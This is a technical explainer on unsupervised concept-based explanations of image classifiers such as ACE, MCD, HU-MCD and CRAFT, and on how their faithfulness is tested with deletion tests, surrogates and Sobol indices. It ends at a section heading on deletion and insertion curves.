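# Unsupervised concept-based explanations of vision networks: how to measure whether they are faithful

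## What concept explanations are and what it means for one to be faithful

Concept-based explanations describe what a trained image classifier responds to in terms of visual patterns that people can recognise, such as wheels, fur or sky. They were developed as an alternative to heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. A heatmap shows where those pixels are but not what about them mattered. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) examines a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard network classified as a shovel. It attributes the error to patterns the network recognised as dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people tend to wear when they clear snow from a driveway.

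Some of these methods are unsupervised, meaning that nobody specifies in advance which patterns to look for. An unsupervised method finds recurring patterns in the numbers inside the network, shows each one as a row of image patches, and scores how much it matters to the output. The results often look right, but that doesn't show they are faithful, because a row of tyres next to the label "police van" looks right whether or not tyres affected the network's answer.

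Interpretability is how well people can understand an explanation, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model computes. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) lists them as separate criteria, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other.

### The classifier in two parts

A classifier can be cut at one of its layers into two parts. The first part, g, turns an image x into a vector of numbers h = g(x), called the embedding. The second part, f, turns h into one raw score per class, called a logit. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network used in many of this field's experiments, the cut is usually just before the last layer, where h has 2,048 numbers. Slightly earlier, the network has 2,048 numbers for each of 49 positions on a seven-by-seven grid over the image, and it averages these over the 49 positions to get h. An embedding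 can therefore represent a whole image or one region of it.

With the cut in that place, f is a single linear layer. For class i it computes

logit_i = w_i · h + b_i

where w_i is a vector of weights that the network learned for the class, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and b_i is a constant. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results sum to one. Only the differences between logits survive this step. Adding ten to every logit changes no probability at all, and a class that leads by a few points takes nearly everything. An explanation can thus get the probabilities right and the logits wrong.

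### Directions, scores and importances

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) describes every unsupervised concept explanation using the same three components. A concept direction, also called a concept activation vector (CAV), is a vector v_k that represents one concept and has the same dimension as the embedding h. A concept score is how strongly the concept is present in h. In the simplest case it is the dot product h · v_k, though some methods compute it by solving a small optimisation problem. A concept importance, α_k, is a number for how much the concept matters to one class.

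Suppose an explanation of the class "police van" gives the wheel direction an importance of 2 and the lettering direction an importance of 5, and a photograph scores 3 on wheels and 1 on lettering. Multiplying each score by its importance and adding the results gives 6 + 5 = 11. Wheels contributed slightly more than lettering in this photograph, even though a unit of lettering counts for more. People do roughly this sum in their heads when they read such an explanation.

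Many methods look for class-specific concepts by finding directions for each class separately, using only images of that class. Others find one set of shared concepts from images of all classes.

People can't interpret a direction from its 2,048 numbers, so these methods illustrate it with images. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues cut the images into crops, run the crops through g, and display those that score highest on the concept. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (ICE), Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) pick whole training images with high average scores. They rescale each image's map of scores from 0 to 1 and highlight only the regions above 0.5. ACE, an early automatic method, finds the patches before the direction. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) cut images of a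 class into segments, group segments with similar embeddings, and treat each group as a concept. For police vans, two of the most important groups were the tyre and the police logo.

The label "tyre" is supplied by a person looking at the patches. It is never used in any calculation, and the patches aren't used once the method has found its directions. The patches are also only the highest-scoring examples. A photograph with a middling score on the "tyre" direction may contain nothing that anyone would call a tyre, but its score is still included in the sum.

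### Finding the directions

Stack the embeddings of n images or patches as the rows of a matrix A. The shared idea is to approximate A with a small number of directions:

A ≈ U Vᵀ

The columns of V are the concept directions and each row of U holds the scores of one embedding, so the reconstruction U Vᵀ approximates each embedding as a weighted sum of concept directions. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main methods all minimise the same squared difference between A and U Vᵀ, but place different constraints on U and V.

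- K-means sorts the embeddings into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a direction. Each embedding belongs to exactly one concept, so a patch cannot be part wheel and part road.
- Principal component analysis (PCA), which people usually compute with a singular value decomposition (SVD), picks perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most. No other method reconstructs better with the same number of directions, but a concept that is equally present in every image of a class may go missing because it does not vary.
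- Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) permits no negative numbers in U or V, so it can only add parts together and never cancel them. People tend to find the resulting concepts easier to name; ICE and CRAFT both use it.
- A sparse autoencoder trains a small neural network to compute the scores, under pressure to keep most of them at zero, and rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum of learned directions. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found that on four large vision models it reconstructed better than the older methods at the same sparsity.

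*Holistic Approach*, by Fel and colleagues, reports relative reconstruction errors on ResNet-50 of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means, averaged over ten classes of the photograph collection ImageNet. The error is therefore more than half as long as the embedding itself. PCA's reconstructions can also contain negative values at a point where the network only produces values of zero or more. Such a vector is called off-manifold, meaning that it is unlike those the network produces from real images, and how f responds to it may reveal little about how f normally behaves.

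A large reconstruction error may have little effect on the output, since the output may not depend on the missing part. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, proved that if f can stretch the distance between two embeddings by at most a factor L, then running f on the reconstruction gives an output error of at most L times the reconstruction error. The same bound applies to incompleteness, which is how much of the model's output can't be recovered from the concept scores even by the best possible method. On a ResNet-50, with the cut before the final layer, the actual output error was about a quarter of the bound, because most of what the concepts missed lay in directions that barely affect the final layer's output. A method can therefore predict the logits better than its reconstruction of h suggests, which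 is a reason to measure the output error directly.

### Explaining a model and replacing it

A different approach starts from concepts that a person supplies. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector for this purpose. For the concept "striped", someone collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of embeddings. The "striped" direction is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The importance of stripes for zebras is the share of zebra images for which moving the embedding slightly in that direction raises the zebra logit.

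The meaning of such a concept is clear from the start, which is an advantage over a row of patches that somebody has to interpret. However, the method can only test concepts that somebody thought of. Ghorbani and colleagues say they automated the search mainly because the list of possible concepts is endless and people may pick the wrong ones. The network may also lack the concept that people choose to test.

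Concept bottleneck models avoid that last problem by building a different network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a model to predict human-chosen concepts from the image and then to predict the answer from those concepts alone. They used ten clinical variables, including bone spurs, for knee x-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, for 200 species of bird. A radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can change that value and see how the prediction changes. The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. On birds, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of images, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, and on x-rays the bottleneck did slightly better. Linear classifiers that predicted the bird attributes from the ordinary network got 9.3% of them wrong, while the bottleneck models got about 3% wrong.

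All of this explains only the new network and leaves the old one, which may already be in use, as opaque as before. Bottleneck models can also be unfaithful, because their concept values can carry extra information about the image that the last stage can use in place of the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes remedies such as restricting each concept value to yes or no.

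An unsupervised explanation can also end up replacing part of the classifier it was meant to explain. Zhang and colleagues point out that one could discard the classifier's final layers and use their concept-based approximation instead. With 30 or more concepts from NMF or PCA, this would reduce accuracy by 2 to 5% but make the explanation 100% faithful to the new classifier. That may be a sensible trade in some settings, but it provides no evidence that the explanation is faithful to the original classifier.

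### Faithfulness as a distance

Write E(x) for the explanation of image x, that is, its concept scores together with the importances. To compare an explanation with a model, something has to turn E(x) back into a predicted output. That something is the surrogate, s. Kumar and Ahuja then define faithfulness as

Faith(E; d, s) = average over images x of d( f(g(x)), s(E(x)) )

where d is a measure of distance between two outputs. In their formula the average runs over every possible input; in practice testers take a set of images that the method did not train on. The name is a little perverse, since a bigger number means a less faithful explanation and zero is perfect.

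The definition leaves s and d open, and the same explanation can be rated very differently depending on which ones the tester chooses. The explanation gets credit for whatever calculation the surrogate s performs. In SURF, Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, s multiplies the concept scores by their importances and adds the results, which a reader could in principle do by hand from the explanation shown. But s can also be a neural network, and then a low error may be due more to the surrogate than to the concepts.

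The choice of d determines which differences between the surrogate and the model are counted. Suppose there are three classes, the model's logits are 4, 2 and 0, and the surrogate's are 1, 0.5 and 0. This image counts as a success under top-1 agreement, which is the share of images on which surrogate and model rank the same class first. Yet the average logit error is 1.5, and after softmax the model gives its top class 87% while the surrogate gives it 51%. Top-1 agreement does not measure this difference in confidence.

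Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, sort out how much matching a claim of faithfulness involves. UFO is a method for building explanations from a fixed list of human-named concepts, but its three strengths of faithfulness carry over to unsupervised ones:

- Strongest: the explanation reproduces all of the model's outputs on all possible images. Nobody can optimise for this directly, or check it by testing, because nobody has all possible images.
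- Middle: it reproduces all of the outputs, but only on a chosen set of images.
- Weakest: it reproduces only the predicted class on that set.

The last two kinds differ widely. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a scene classifier with 16 concepts, once by fitting all of its outputs and once by fitting only its predictions, and then measured the distance between each explanation's outputs and the model's. On fine-grained scene labels, the average distance was 2.20 when they fitted all outputs and 23.80 when they fitted only predictions. They suggest that an end user who wants to know why the model labelled a photograph "bedroom" may be satisfied with the weakest kind, while a developer looking for faults needs the full set of scores explained. That seems reasonable as long as whoever reports the result says which kind it is.

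### A perfect score that explains nothing

An explanation with zero error is easy to build. Each class gets a single concept direction, which is its weight vector w_i from the final linear layer scaled to length one. The concept's importance is the vector's original length. For every image, score times importance is then exactly w_i · h, and adding the constant b_i gives the logit. This explanation meets even the strongest of the three definitions. Kumar and Ahuja use it as their example of a perfect explanation, reasoning that nothing is more faithful to a model than the model itself.

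A single concept for "police van" would be useless to a viewer. It would appear as a row of the most police-van-like patches, showing only that the network predicts "police van" when an image contains something like a police van. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, and nobody would need both. Some loss of fidelity is therefore to be expected. For example, people find it easier to reason with concepts recorded as yes or no, but in the UFO experiments on telling indoor from outdoor scenes, recording them this way raised the distance from the model's outputs from 0.93 to 4.20.

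More than one set of concepts can also have zero error. For example, if the embedding has only two numbers and the class weights are (3, 4), one explanation could use two directions, (1, 0) with importance 3 and (0, 1) with importance 4, while another could use the single direction (0.6, 0.8) with importance 5. Both give identical logits for every image, so no test based only on outputs can distinguish them, although the image patches they show could be quite different. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which means that they produce them by the same internal steps. The formula above measures behavioural faithfulness. Concept methods have a stronger claim to explanatory faithfulness than a mimic trained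 from scratch on pixels, because they start from the model's own embedding. Still, a low error is best treated as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, which makes a high error more informative.

### No answer key

Unlike a classifier, a faithfulness test has no labels to check its results against. Checking whether it ranks explanations correctly would require knowing which concepts the network really uses and how much each one matters, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation.

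One solution is to build a network for which we partly know what it relies on. Kim and colleagues added captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the caption matched the picture. They trained four networks on different versions of this dataset, then tested each on pictures without captions. The more accurate a network remained, the more it had relied on the picture rather than the caption. Their importance scores closely tracked this reliance. However, the experiment compares only two concepts, in networks trained for the purpose, and Kim and colleagues call the result an approximated ground truth. It does not show what an ordinary network with a thousand classes uses to recognise a police van.

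A more modest check is whether a test can distinguish an explanation from noise. Kim and colleagues noticed that a randomly chosen set of pictures also yields a concept direction and an importance score. To guard against this, they relearned each direction many times, typically 500, against fresh random pictures, and dropped any concept whose scores did not differ reliably from one half. A measure's random baseline is the score it gives to random concepts or random importances. If real concepts score no higher than this baseline, their scores do not show that they are faithful.

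Researchers use two kinds of faithfulness tests on ordinary networks. A deletion test removes concepts from the image or from inside the network, starting with the most important, and records how the output changes. Researchers treat a fast drop in the output as a sign of faithfulness. A surrogate test computes an output from the explanation and measures how far that output is from the model's.

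## ACE, MCD and HU-MCD: judging concepts by removing parts of the image

The most direct way to remove a concept is to cover the part of the photograph that shows it. If a network classifies a picture as a police van because of the tyres, hiding them should change the classification. ACE, MCD and HU-MCD, three methods that build on one another, all use this kind of deletion test. They differ in what they put in place of the hidden part, and this choice can affect the result as much as the concepts do.

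### How ACE finds and ranks its concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a convolutional network, using 100 randomly selected ImageNet classes. ACE handles each class separately, starting from 50 training images of that class.

1. It cuts every image into pieces of roughly uniform colour and texture, once into 15 pieces, once into 50 and once into 80. Large pieces tend to contain whole objects, and small ones textures.
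2. The network accepts only full-size images, so ACE enlarges each piece without regard to its proportions and fills the space around it with flat grey. It then runs the piece through the network up to a layer some way before the output and records the embedding.
3. K-means sorts these embeddings into 25 clusters.
4. ACE keeps the 40 pieces nearest to each cluster's centre. It also drops whole clusters that are too small or come from too few images, such as a cluster of grass pieces that all come from one photograph.
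5. Each surviving cluster is a concept, and ACE gives it an importance score.

The fourth step makes the concepts look tidier. However, a network may well rely on something that appears in only a few images, and ACE does not measure how much of the network's behaviour is left unexplained when it drops those clusters.

The importance score is the one that Kim and colleagues used for stripes and zebras. They named it TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. ACE finds the concept direction v from a cluster's pieces instead of hand-picked pictures. For an image with embedding h, TCAV then measures how fast the logit of class i changes as h moves along v:

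S(x) = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [f_i(h + εv) − f_i(h)] / ε = ∇f_i(h) · v

S is a directional derivative. The gradient ∇f_i(h) lists how fast the logit changes with each number in h, and the dot product with v combines those rates into the rate of change along v. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a tiny step towards the concept raises the logit by 0.4 times the length of the step.

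The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive S, so only the sign of S matters. A concept that raises the logit very slightly on every image scores 1, while a concept that raises it a lot on 70% of the images and lowers it on the others scores 0.7. At the final linear layer the score would be nearly useless, because the gradient there is the same weight vector w_i for every image and the score could only be 0 or 1. ACE avoids this by working at an earlier layer. S also measures the effect of slightly increasing a concept, which need not match the effect of removing it, so a high TCAV score may not correctly predict the result of the deletion test.

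Some of the rankings are surprising enough to be worth testing. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected from this class, so the network could easily have learned to rely on jerseys.

### ACE's tests

Ghorbani and colleagues adapted two tests from earlier work on pixel heatmaps. The first is a search for the smallest sufficient concepts, the fewest that let the network predict the right class when everything else is hidden. The second is a search for the smallest destroying concepts, the fewest whose removal makes the prediction wrong. In practice, they added or removed concepts one at a time, starting from the top of the TCAV ranking.

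They used 1,000 validation images from the same 100 classes, cut each image into pieces as before, and assigned each piece to the concept whose examples it most resembled. Showing the network only the five most important concepts restored accuracy to about 80% of its original level. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right.

These numbers are less decisive than they seem because they are based on how many concepts were removed, not how many pixels. Five concepts that include some large pieces may cover most of a van, and hiding most of a van would make any classifier fail, however the concepts were chosen. Ghorbani and colleagues also plotted the results of removing concepts in random order and in reverse order. This control is useful because the same grey appears in all three conditions, but it is fair only if high-ranked and low-ranked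 concepts cover similar areas.

Duplicate concepts can bias the result in the opposite direction. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts, all with similarly high scores. Removing the wavy sea from a picture that also contains calm sea may barely change the prediction, even if the network depends heavily on the sea.

A further experiment is more persuasive than either curve. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image, making 100 such collages per class. The network classified more than 80% of the collages correctly for 20 classes, and over 40% for more than half of the classes, whereas guessing would be right once in a thousand times. A strange image can easily cause a wrong answer, but it is much less likely to produce the one right answer out of a thousand. Success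 at adding concepts is therefore better evidence than success at removing them. However, it shows only that zebra stripes are enough for the network to classify an image as "zebra", not that the network needs them when the rest of the animal is there.

### MCD: concepts with several directions

Vielhaben, Bluecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, objected to how ACE prepares its pieces. A stretched tyre on a grey square is unlike the network's usual input, so its embedding may be a poor guide to how the network represents tyres. MCD instead runs the whole photograph through the network and collects the vector at each grid position just before the final averaging.

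MCD also lets a concept be a subspace instead of a single direction. A subspace is all the vectors you can make by adding multiples of several directions, so two directions give a plane. This allows a concept to vary in several ways, as a tyre might in size, angle and hubcap, whereas a single direction can only be present to a greater or lesser degree. To find the subspaces, MCD writes each vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible and groups vectors that appear in one another's combinations. PCA then finds the main directions in each group.

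With K concepts, MCD splits the embedding into parts:

h = h¹ + h² + … + hᴷ + h^⊥

Here h¹ lies in the subspace of the first concept, h² in that of the second, and so on. The last part, h^⊥, lies in the orthogonal complement, which is the set of all vectors perpendicular to every concept. There is exactly one way to make this split, provided that no concept's directions can be built from those of the others. Taking the dot product of both sides with the class weights w_i and adding the constant gives

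logit_i = w_i · h¹ + w_i · h² + … + w_i · hᴷ + w_i · h^⊥ + b_i

Each term is one concept's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit. Vielhaben and colleagues call this a completeness relation and present it as a guarantee that the concepts relate to the model's reasoning.

The guarantee doesn't distinguish good concepts from random ones, because the leftover contains whatever the concepts miss, so the contributions always add up to the logit. Suppose the embedding is (2, 1, 4), the class weights are (3, 2, −1) and the constant is zero, so that the logit is 6 + 2 − 4 = 4. Let one concept consist of multiples of (1, 0, 0) and another of multiples of (1, 1, 0). The embedding then splits into (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and a leftover of (0, 0, 4), which contribute 3, 5 and −4, for a total of 4. If we replace both concepts with a single arbitrary direction, (0, 1, 0), it contributes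 2 and the leftover (2, 0, 4) contributes another 2, so the total is again 4.

The exact sum is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. What matters is how much of it the concepts supply without the leftover, and Vielhaben and colleagues have a score for that:

η = 1 − |w^⊥|² / |w|²

where w^⊥ is the part of the class weights that lies in the orthogonal complement. In the example, η is 0.93 for the two original concepts and 0.29 for the arbitrary one, so it does tell them apart. But it depends only on the weights and never on an image. With η at 0.93, the leftover still took 4 points off a subtotal of 8, because this particular embedding happened to be large in a direction to which the class gives little weight.

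Vielhaben and colleagues tested MCD on ten ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, and chose the number of concepts so that η reached 0.5. This took an average of 4.8 concepts with about 44 directions each, compared with about 147 one-dimensional concepts from PCA. Together, MCD's concepts span about 210 of the embedding's 2,048 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would have an average η of about 0.1, so MCD's concepts capture roughly five times as much of the class weights as chance would. But half of the weights' squared length still lies in the remaining dimensions, which number more than 1,800.

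Kumar and Ahuja call such leftovers uninterpretable and say that an explanation cannot show them to a user. Vielhaben and colleagues, however, display the leftover as a map over the image, which for a police van mainly covers the background. This map has the same weakness as any heatmap. The leftover also has no distinct pattern, since MCD defines it only as what the concepts do not capture.

The concepts themselves are also harder to interpret than single directions. A single direction contributes its concept score times a fixed number to the logit, but with 44 directions, two images can express a concept equally strongly and get opposite contributions from it, depending on where in the subspace they fall. Vielhaben and colleagues compared maps of how strongly each concept was present with the positive parts of maps of its contribution, and found an average correlation of only 0.45. They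 regard this as a successful sanity check. It also means that someone who sees a strong "tyre" region can't infer how much the tyre added to the score.

### A deletion test that one big concept can win

Vielhaben and colleagues compared MCD with ACE using the destroying test, with two improvements. They filled the removed regions by inpainting, which continues the surrounding colours into the hole, and they plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed instead of the number of concepts. They left out the sufficiency test because it starts with almost the whole image hidden, and they did not trust inpainting to fill such a large area realistically.

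They also pointed out that a method can get the steepest possible fall by treating the whole object as one concept, since removing that concept removes the object. Such an explanation would be no more informative than a heatmap. Something close to this happened with the PCA concepts and with a version of MCD that forced its concepts to be perpendicular. Removing the first concept lowered accuracy, but removing more concepts hardly changed it. In a picture of a golden retriever, neither method separated the head from the fur.

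Vielhaben and colleagues therefore set those two methods aside, and MCD had the steepest fall among the rest. The decision was sensible, but they had to make it by looking at the concepts, because a steep fall is supposed to count as a good result on this test. The comparison with ACE was also uneven, because MCD removed concepts in an order computed for each image, while ACE has only one ranking per class. Some of MCD's advantage may therefore come from the better-informed order rather than from better concepts.

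### What HU-MCD changes

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues introduce HU-MCD in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. It keeps MCD's subspaces and exact sum but, like ACE, starts from pieces of the image. MCD's regions follow a coarse grid and often cut across objects. HU-MCD gets its pieces from the Segment Anything Model, a large pretrained network that outlines objects and their parts much more accurately than ACE's colour-based method. HU-MCD uses 400 images per class and keeps the finest set of pieces that each cover at least 1% of the image.

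This brings back ACE's problem of how to feed an irregular piece to a network that expects a full photograph. HU-MCD adapts layer masking, a technique from Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, which in effect runs the network on an image with an irregular outline. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of the previous layer. Layer masking sends a record of which positions are visible through the network along with the image. Before each convolution, it fills the hidden positions along the border with the average of their visible neighbours, so that no sharp edge appears. Afterwards, it keeps every output whose window included a visible position and blanks the others. The averaging near the end of the network then counts only visible positions.

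Grobrügge and colleagues found the border filling too aggressive. If a piece follows the outline of a tyre, smearing its border outwards can destroy the round shape. They therefore give the first layer the whole photograph and begin masking after it. In ResNet-50 the first layer's windows are seven pixels wide, so each piece keeps a narrow rim of its surroundings. With this rim, a large piece of background with a dog-shaped hole in it might reveal the dog, so they shrink any piece that covers more than a quarter of the image by the width of the window. They describe the whole arrangement as pragmatic and admit it has flaws.

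They then compared HU-MCD with ACE, MCD and a random baseline on MCD's ten classes, using 50 validation images of each. They ran the deletion test and an insertion test, which starts from a fully hidden image and reveals the concepts one by one, the most relevant first. HU-MCD did best on both. On insertion, ACE was barely better than random, while MCD came closer to HU-MCD and in places matched it. Grobrügge and colleagues give these results only as curves, so the size of HU-MCD's lead is hard to state.

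There are three reasons to be careful with the ranking. ACE again had to use one order per class. Grobrügge and colleagues also ran ACE and MCD according to their original implementations, and if that includes how each method hides a region, the curves depend on the way of hiding regions as well as on the concepts. When Kumar and Ahuja compared HU-MCD with MCD using a measure that removes nothing from the image, HU-MCD did better only when both had few concepts.

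### What grey, inpainting and masking leave behind

Plain fills are a problem because a network processes a grey or black area as part of the image. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and ran a ResNet-50 on the results. As they removed more patches at random, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which are reasonable predictions for a picture full of black squares. The predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, most predictions had little to do with its content.

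Balasubramanian and Feizi found that hiding randomly chosen patches lowered accuracy faster than hiding the most important ones first. Their explanation is that the important patches lie next to each other and leave a single hole, whereas hiding scattered patches makes the image look like a crossword. In that experiment, the arrangement of the hidden patches affected accuracy more than their content did.

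This can make a deletion test worthless. Jain and colleagues showed this with LIME, which scores regions of an image by switching them on and off. They tested a ResNet-50 by removing the image regions that scored highest in each of four explanations: the network's own, one from an identical network trained from a different random start, one from a different type of network, and one drawn at random. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so by this test the random explanation was as good as the network's own.

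They repeated the test on a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a collection of patches and can leave some of them out. The network's own explanation did best, and the random one changed few predictions. The test could distinguish a real explanation from a random one when patches were left out instead of blacked out, which suggests that the black patches had caused the earlier failure.

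None of this proves that ACE's results are an artefact. Jain and colleagues tested region scores, not concepts, and they used black squares on a grid. ACE removes connected pieces and fills them with grey, which Balasubramanian and Feizi found less harmful than black. But grey still leaves hard edges around the hole, and the network's early layers respond strongly to edges. So when accuracy falls after ACE removes the tyres, part of the fall may come from grey shapes of a kind absent from the training images, and the accuracy curve doesn't separate this from the effect of the missing tyres.

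Inpainting avoids the hard edges but typically errs in the opposite direction. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog with its snout cut out. A generative model filling the gap may well draw another snout, because that is the most likely thing to be there. Accuracy then stays high, and the snout looks unimportant. MCD uses an older algorithm that only extends the surrounding image, so it is unlikely to draw a snout. But it can still fill a hole in fur with more fur, or leave a smooth blur where a real photograph would have detail.

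Layer masking uses no fill colour, so the network can't mistake one for part of the image. When Balasubramanian and Feizi used it to hide a random half of the patches in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of the photographs correctly. But they also show that the shape of a hidden region can reveal the class, and HU-MCD makes this somewhat more likely by applying the first layer to the whole photograph. In a deletion test, a visible outline keeps accuracy higher after the object has been removed. In an insertion test, it can help the network classify the image correctly before the relevant concept has been added, which weakens the argument that a method is unlikely to do well on insertion by accident.

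Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests because nobody has established how to delete a concept completely without disturbing others, and because the altered images may be off-manifold. Defenders reply that inpainting and masking are designed to reduce these problems, which is a good answer to the second objection. With masking, a network can still reach 70% accuracy when half the image is hidden, whereas with grey patches it can classify the image as a crossword, so results with masking deserve more trust. Retraining the network on images with holes would reduce the problem further, but then the test would evaluate explanations of a different network.

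The first point is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on image quality. A van without tyres still has wheel arches, and even a perfect edit that also removed the arches would remove more than the tyres.

All of these pixel tests would leave most of an explanation untested even if the image edits were perfect. The explanation supplies only a set of regions and the order in which to remove them, and the original network does everything else. If two concepts have importances of 2 and 5, changing the 5 to 500 doesn't change the order, so the result stays the same. Accuracy also depends only on whether the top class is right, so the tests correspond to the weakest of the three strengths of faithfulness that Ramaswamy and colleagues distinguish.

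### The same concepts, removed from pixels and from weights

Tests of CDISCO show that the effect of removing a concept depends on whether it is removed from the image or from the network's weights. Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, take directions from an SVD of the embeddings and rank them for each class by combining how strongly images express a direction with how strongly the output responds to it. They removed a concept from a photograph by covering the pixels where it scored in the top fifth. About 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes lost at least 80% of their accuracy when the first concept was covered, and 962 did when the first five were covered. But five regions that each take up a fifth of an image could together cover all of it. Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept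 Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, acknowledge that the altered images may themselves confuse the network, and they add a test that leaves the photograph unchanged. They set to zero the weights most closely tied to a concept, for example 204 out of 2,048 for the first concept of "lionfish". Removing five concepts this way lowered accuracy on validation images from 76.2% to 67.6%, a much smaller effect than in the pixel test. Zeroing random weights instead lowered it to 73.4%, so about a third of the fall would have occurred without targeting any concept.

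## CRAFT: judging concepts by removing them inside the network

CRAFT removes a concept from the network's embedding of a photograph, leaving the photograph itself unchanged. It writes the embedding as a sum of concepts, drops one from the sum, and runs the rest of the network on what remains. This avoids the grey patches and telltale outlines of the pixel tests, but two of their problems remain in a different form. Researchers still have to decide what counts as removing a concept, and the altered embedding may be unlike any the network produces from a real image.

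### From crops to concepts

To explain a class, CRAFT collects the images the network assigned to it, correctly or not. Fel and colleagues include the misclassified images because an explanation built only from correctly classified ones could miss the network's biases and mistakes. CRAFT then cuts random crops from these images and enlarges them to full size. Many networks now train on crops, so these inputs are closer to their training data than ACE's pieces surrounded by grey. NMF factorises the crops' embeddings A into scores U and concept directions V, so that A ≈ U Vᵀ. Fel and colleagues use 25 concepts in their experiments.

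For a new image, CRAFT keeps the directions V fixed and searches for the non-negative scores u that bring u Vᵀ closest to the image's embedding. A computer can solve that problem reliably, but finding U and V together is much harder, and NMF may return different concepts for the same data. Fel and colleagues saw little variation between runs but acknowledge that a unique answer isn't guaranteed.

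The last layer has to separate the classes with one weighted sum each, so the layers before it gradually merge the images of a class. A concept found near the output may then mix patterns that the network kept apart earlier, and its row of patches looks like a jumble. CRAFT deals with this by recursion. It takes the 10% of crops that score highest on the jumbled concept, collects their embeddings at an earlier layer, and runs NMF again to get sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues asked participants whether a crop fitted better with a sub-concept or with its parent, and participants picked the sub-concept about three times in four. Recursion therefore helps interpretability, but it makes faithfulness harder to check because more of the network now lies between the concept and the output.

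CRAFT can also show where in an image a concept appears. An ordinary heatmap method measures how a class's logit responds to each pixel, and CRAFT applies the same method to a concept's score. The score comes from a search instead of a formula, so it has no obvious derivative. But the best scores satisfy known equations, and differentiating those equations gives the change in the scores when the embedding changes slightly, a technique called implicit differentiation. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing derivatives through a network, then carries the result back to the pixels. CRAFT located the "dirt" and the "ski pants" in the astronaut photograph this way. Such a map shows what raised the concept's score, but not whether the score mattered to the output.

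### What a Sobol index measures

CRAFT answers that question by disturbing the scores. It multiplies each concept's score by a separate random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the embedding and runs the rest of the network:

Y = f((u ⊙ M) Vᵀ)

Here M is the list of random numbers, ⊙ means "multiply entry by entry", and Y is the logit of the class. With fresh random numbers, Y comes out differently each time. Sobol indices, which come from the study of how a calculation's inputs affect its result, divide the variance of Y among the concepts. The total Sobol index of concept k is

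S_k = E[ Var(Y | every M except M_k) ] / Var(Y)

To compute it, CRAFT fixes the random numbers of all the other concepts, lets only M_k vary, and takes the variance of Y. It then averages that variance over many settings of the other concepts and divides by the overall variance of Y. An unused concept gets 0.

A concept's total index includes its interactions with other concepts. Suppose the logit were the wheel multiplier times the lettering multiplier, so that neither concept had any effect without the other. Wheels on their own would then account for 3/7 of the variance, lettering for another 3/7, and their interaction for the remaining 1/7. Both total indices would include that 1/7, so each would be 4/7. Total indices can therefore add up to more than one.

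Just before the final linear layer, concepts do not interact, so if concept k contributes c_k to the logit, its Sobol index is c_k² divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. A concept that raises the logit by 3 therefore gets the same index as one that lowers it by 3. It would be a mistake to assume that a concept with a high Sobol index counted in favor of the class, since it may have lowered the logit.

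Fel and colleagues replaced the TCAV score with Sobol indices. TCAV depends on gradients, which are noisy in large networks and become noisier further from the output.

### The deletion and insertion curves

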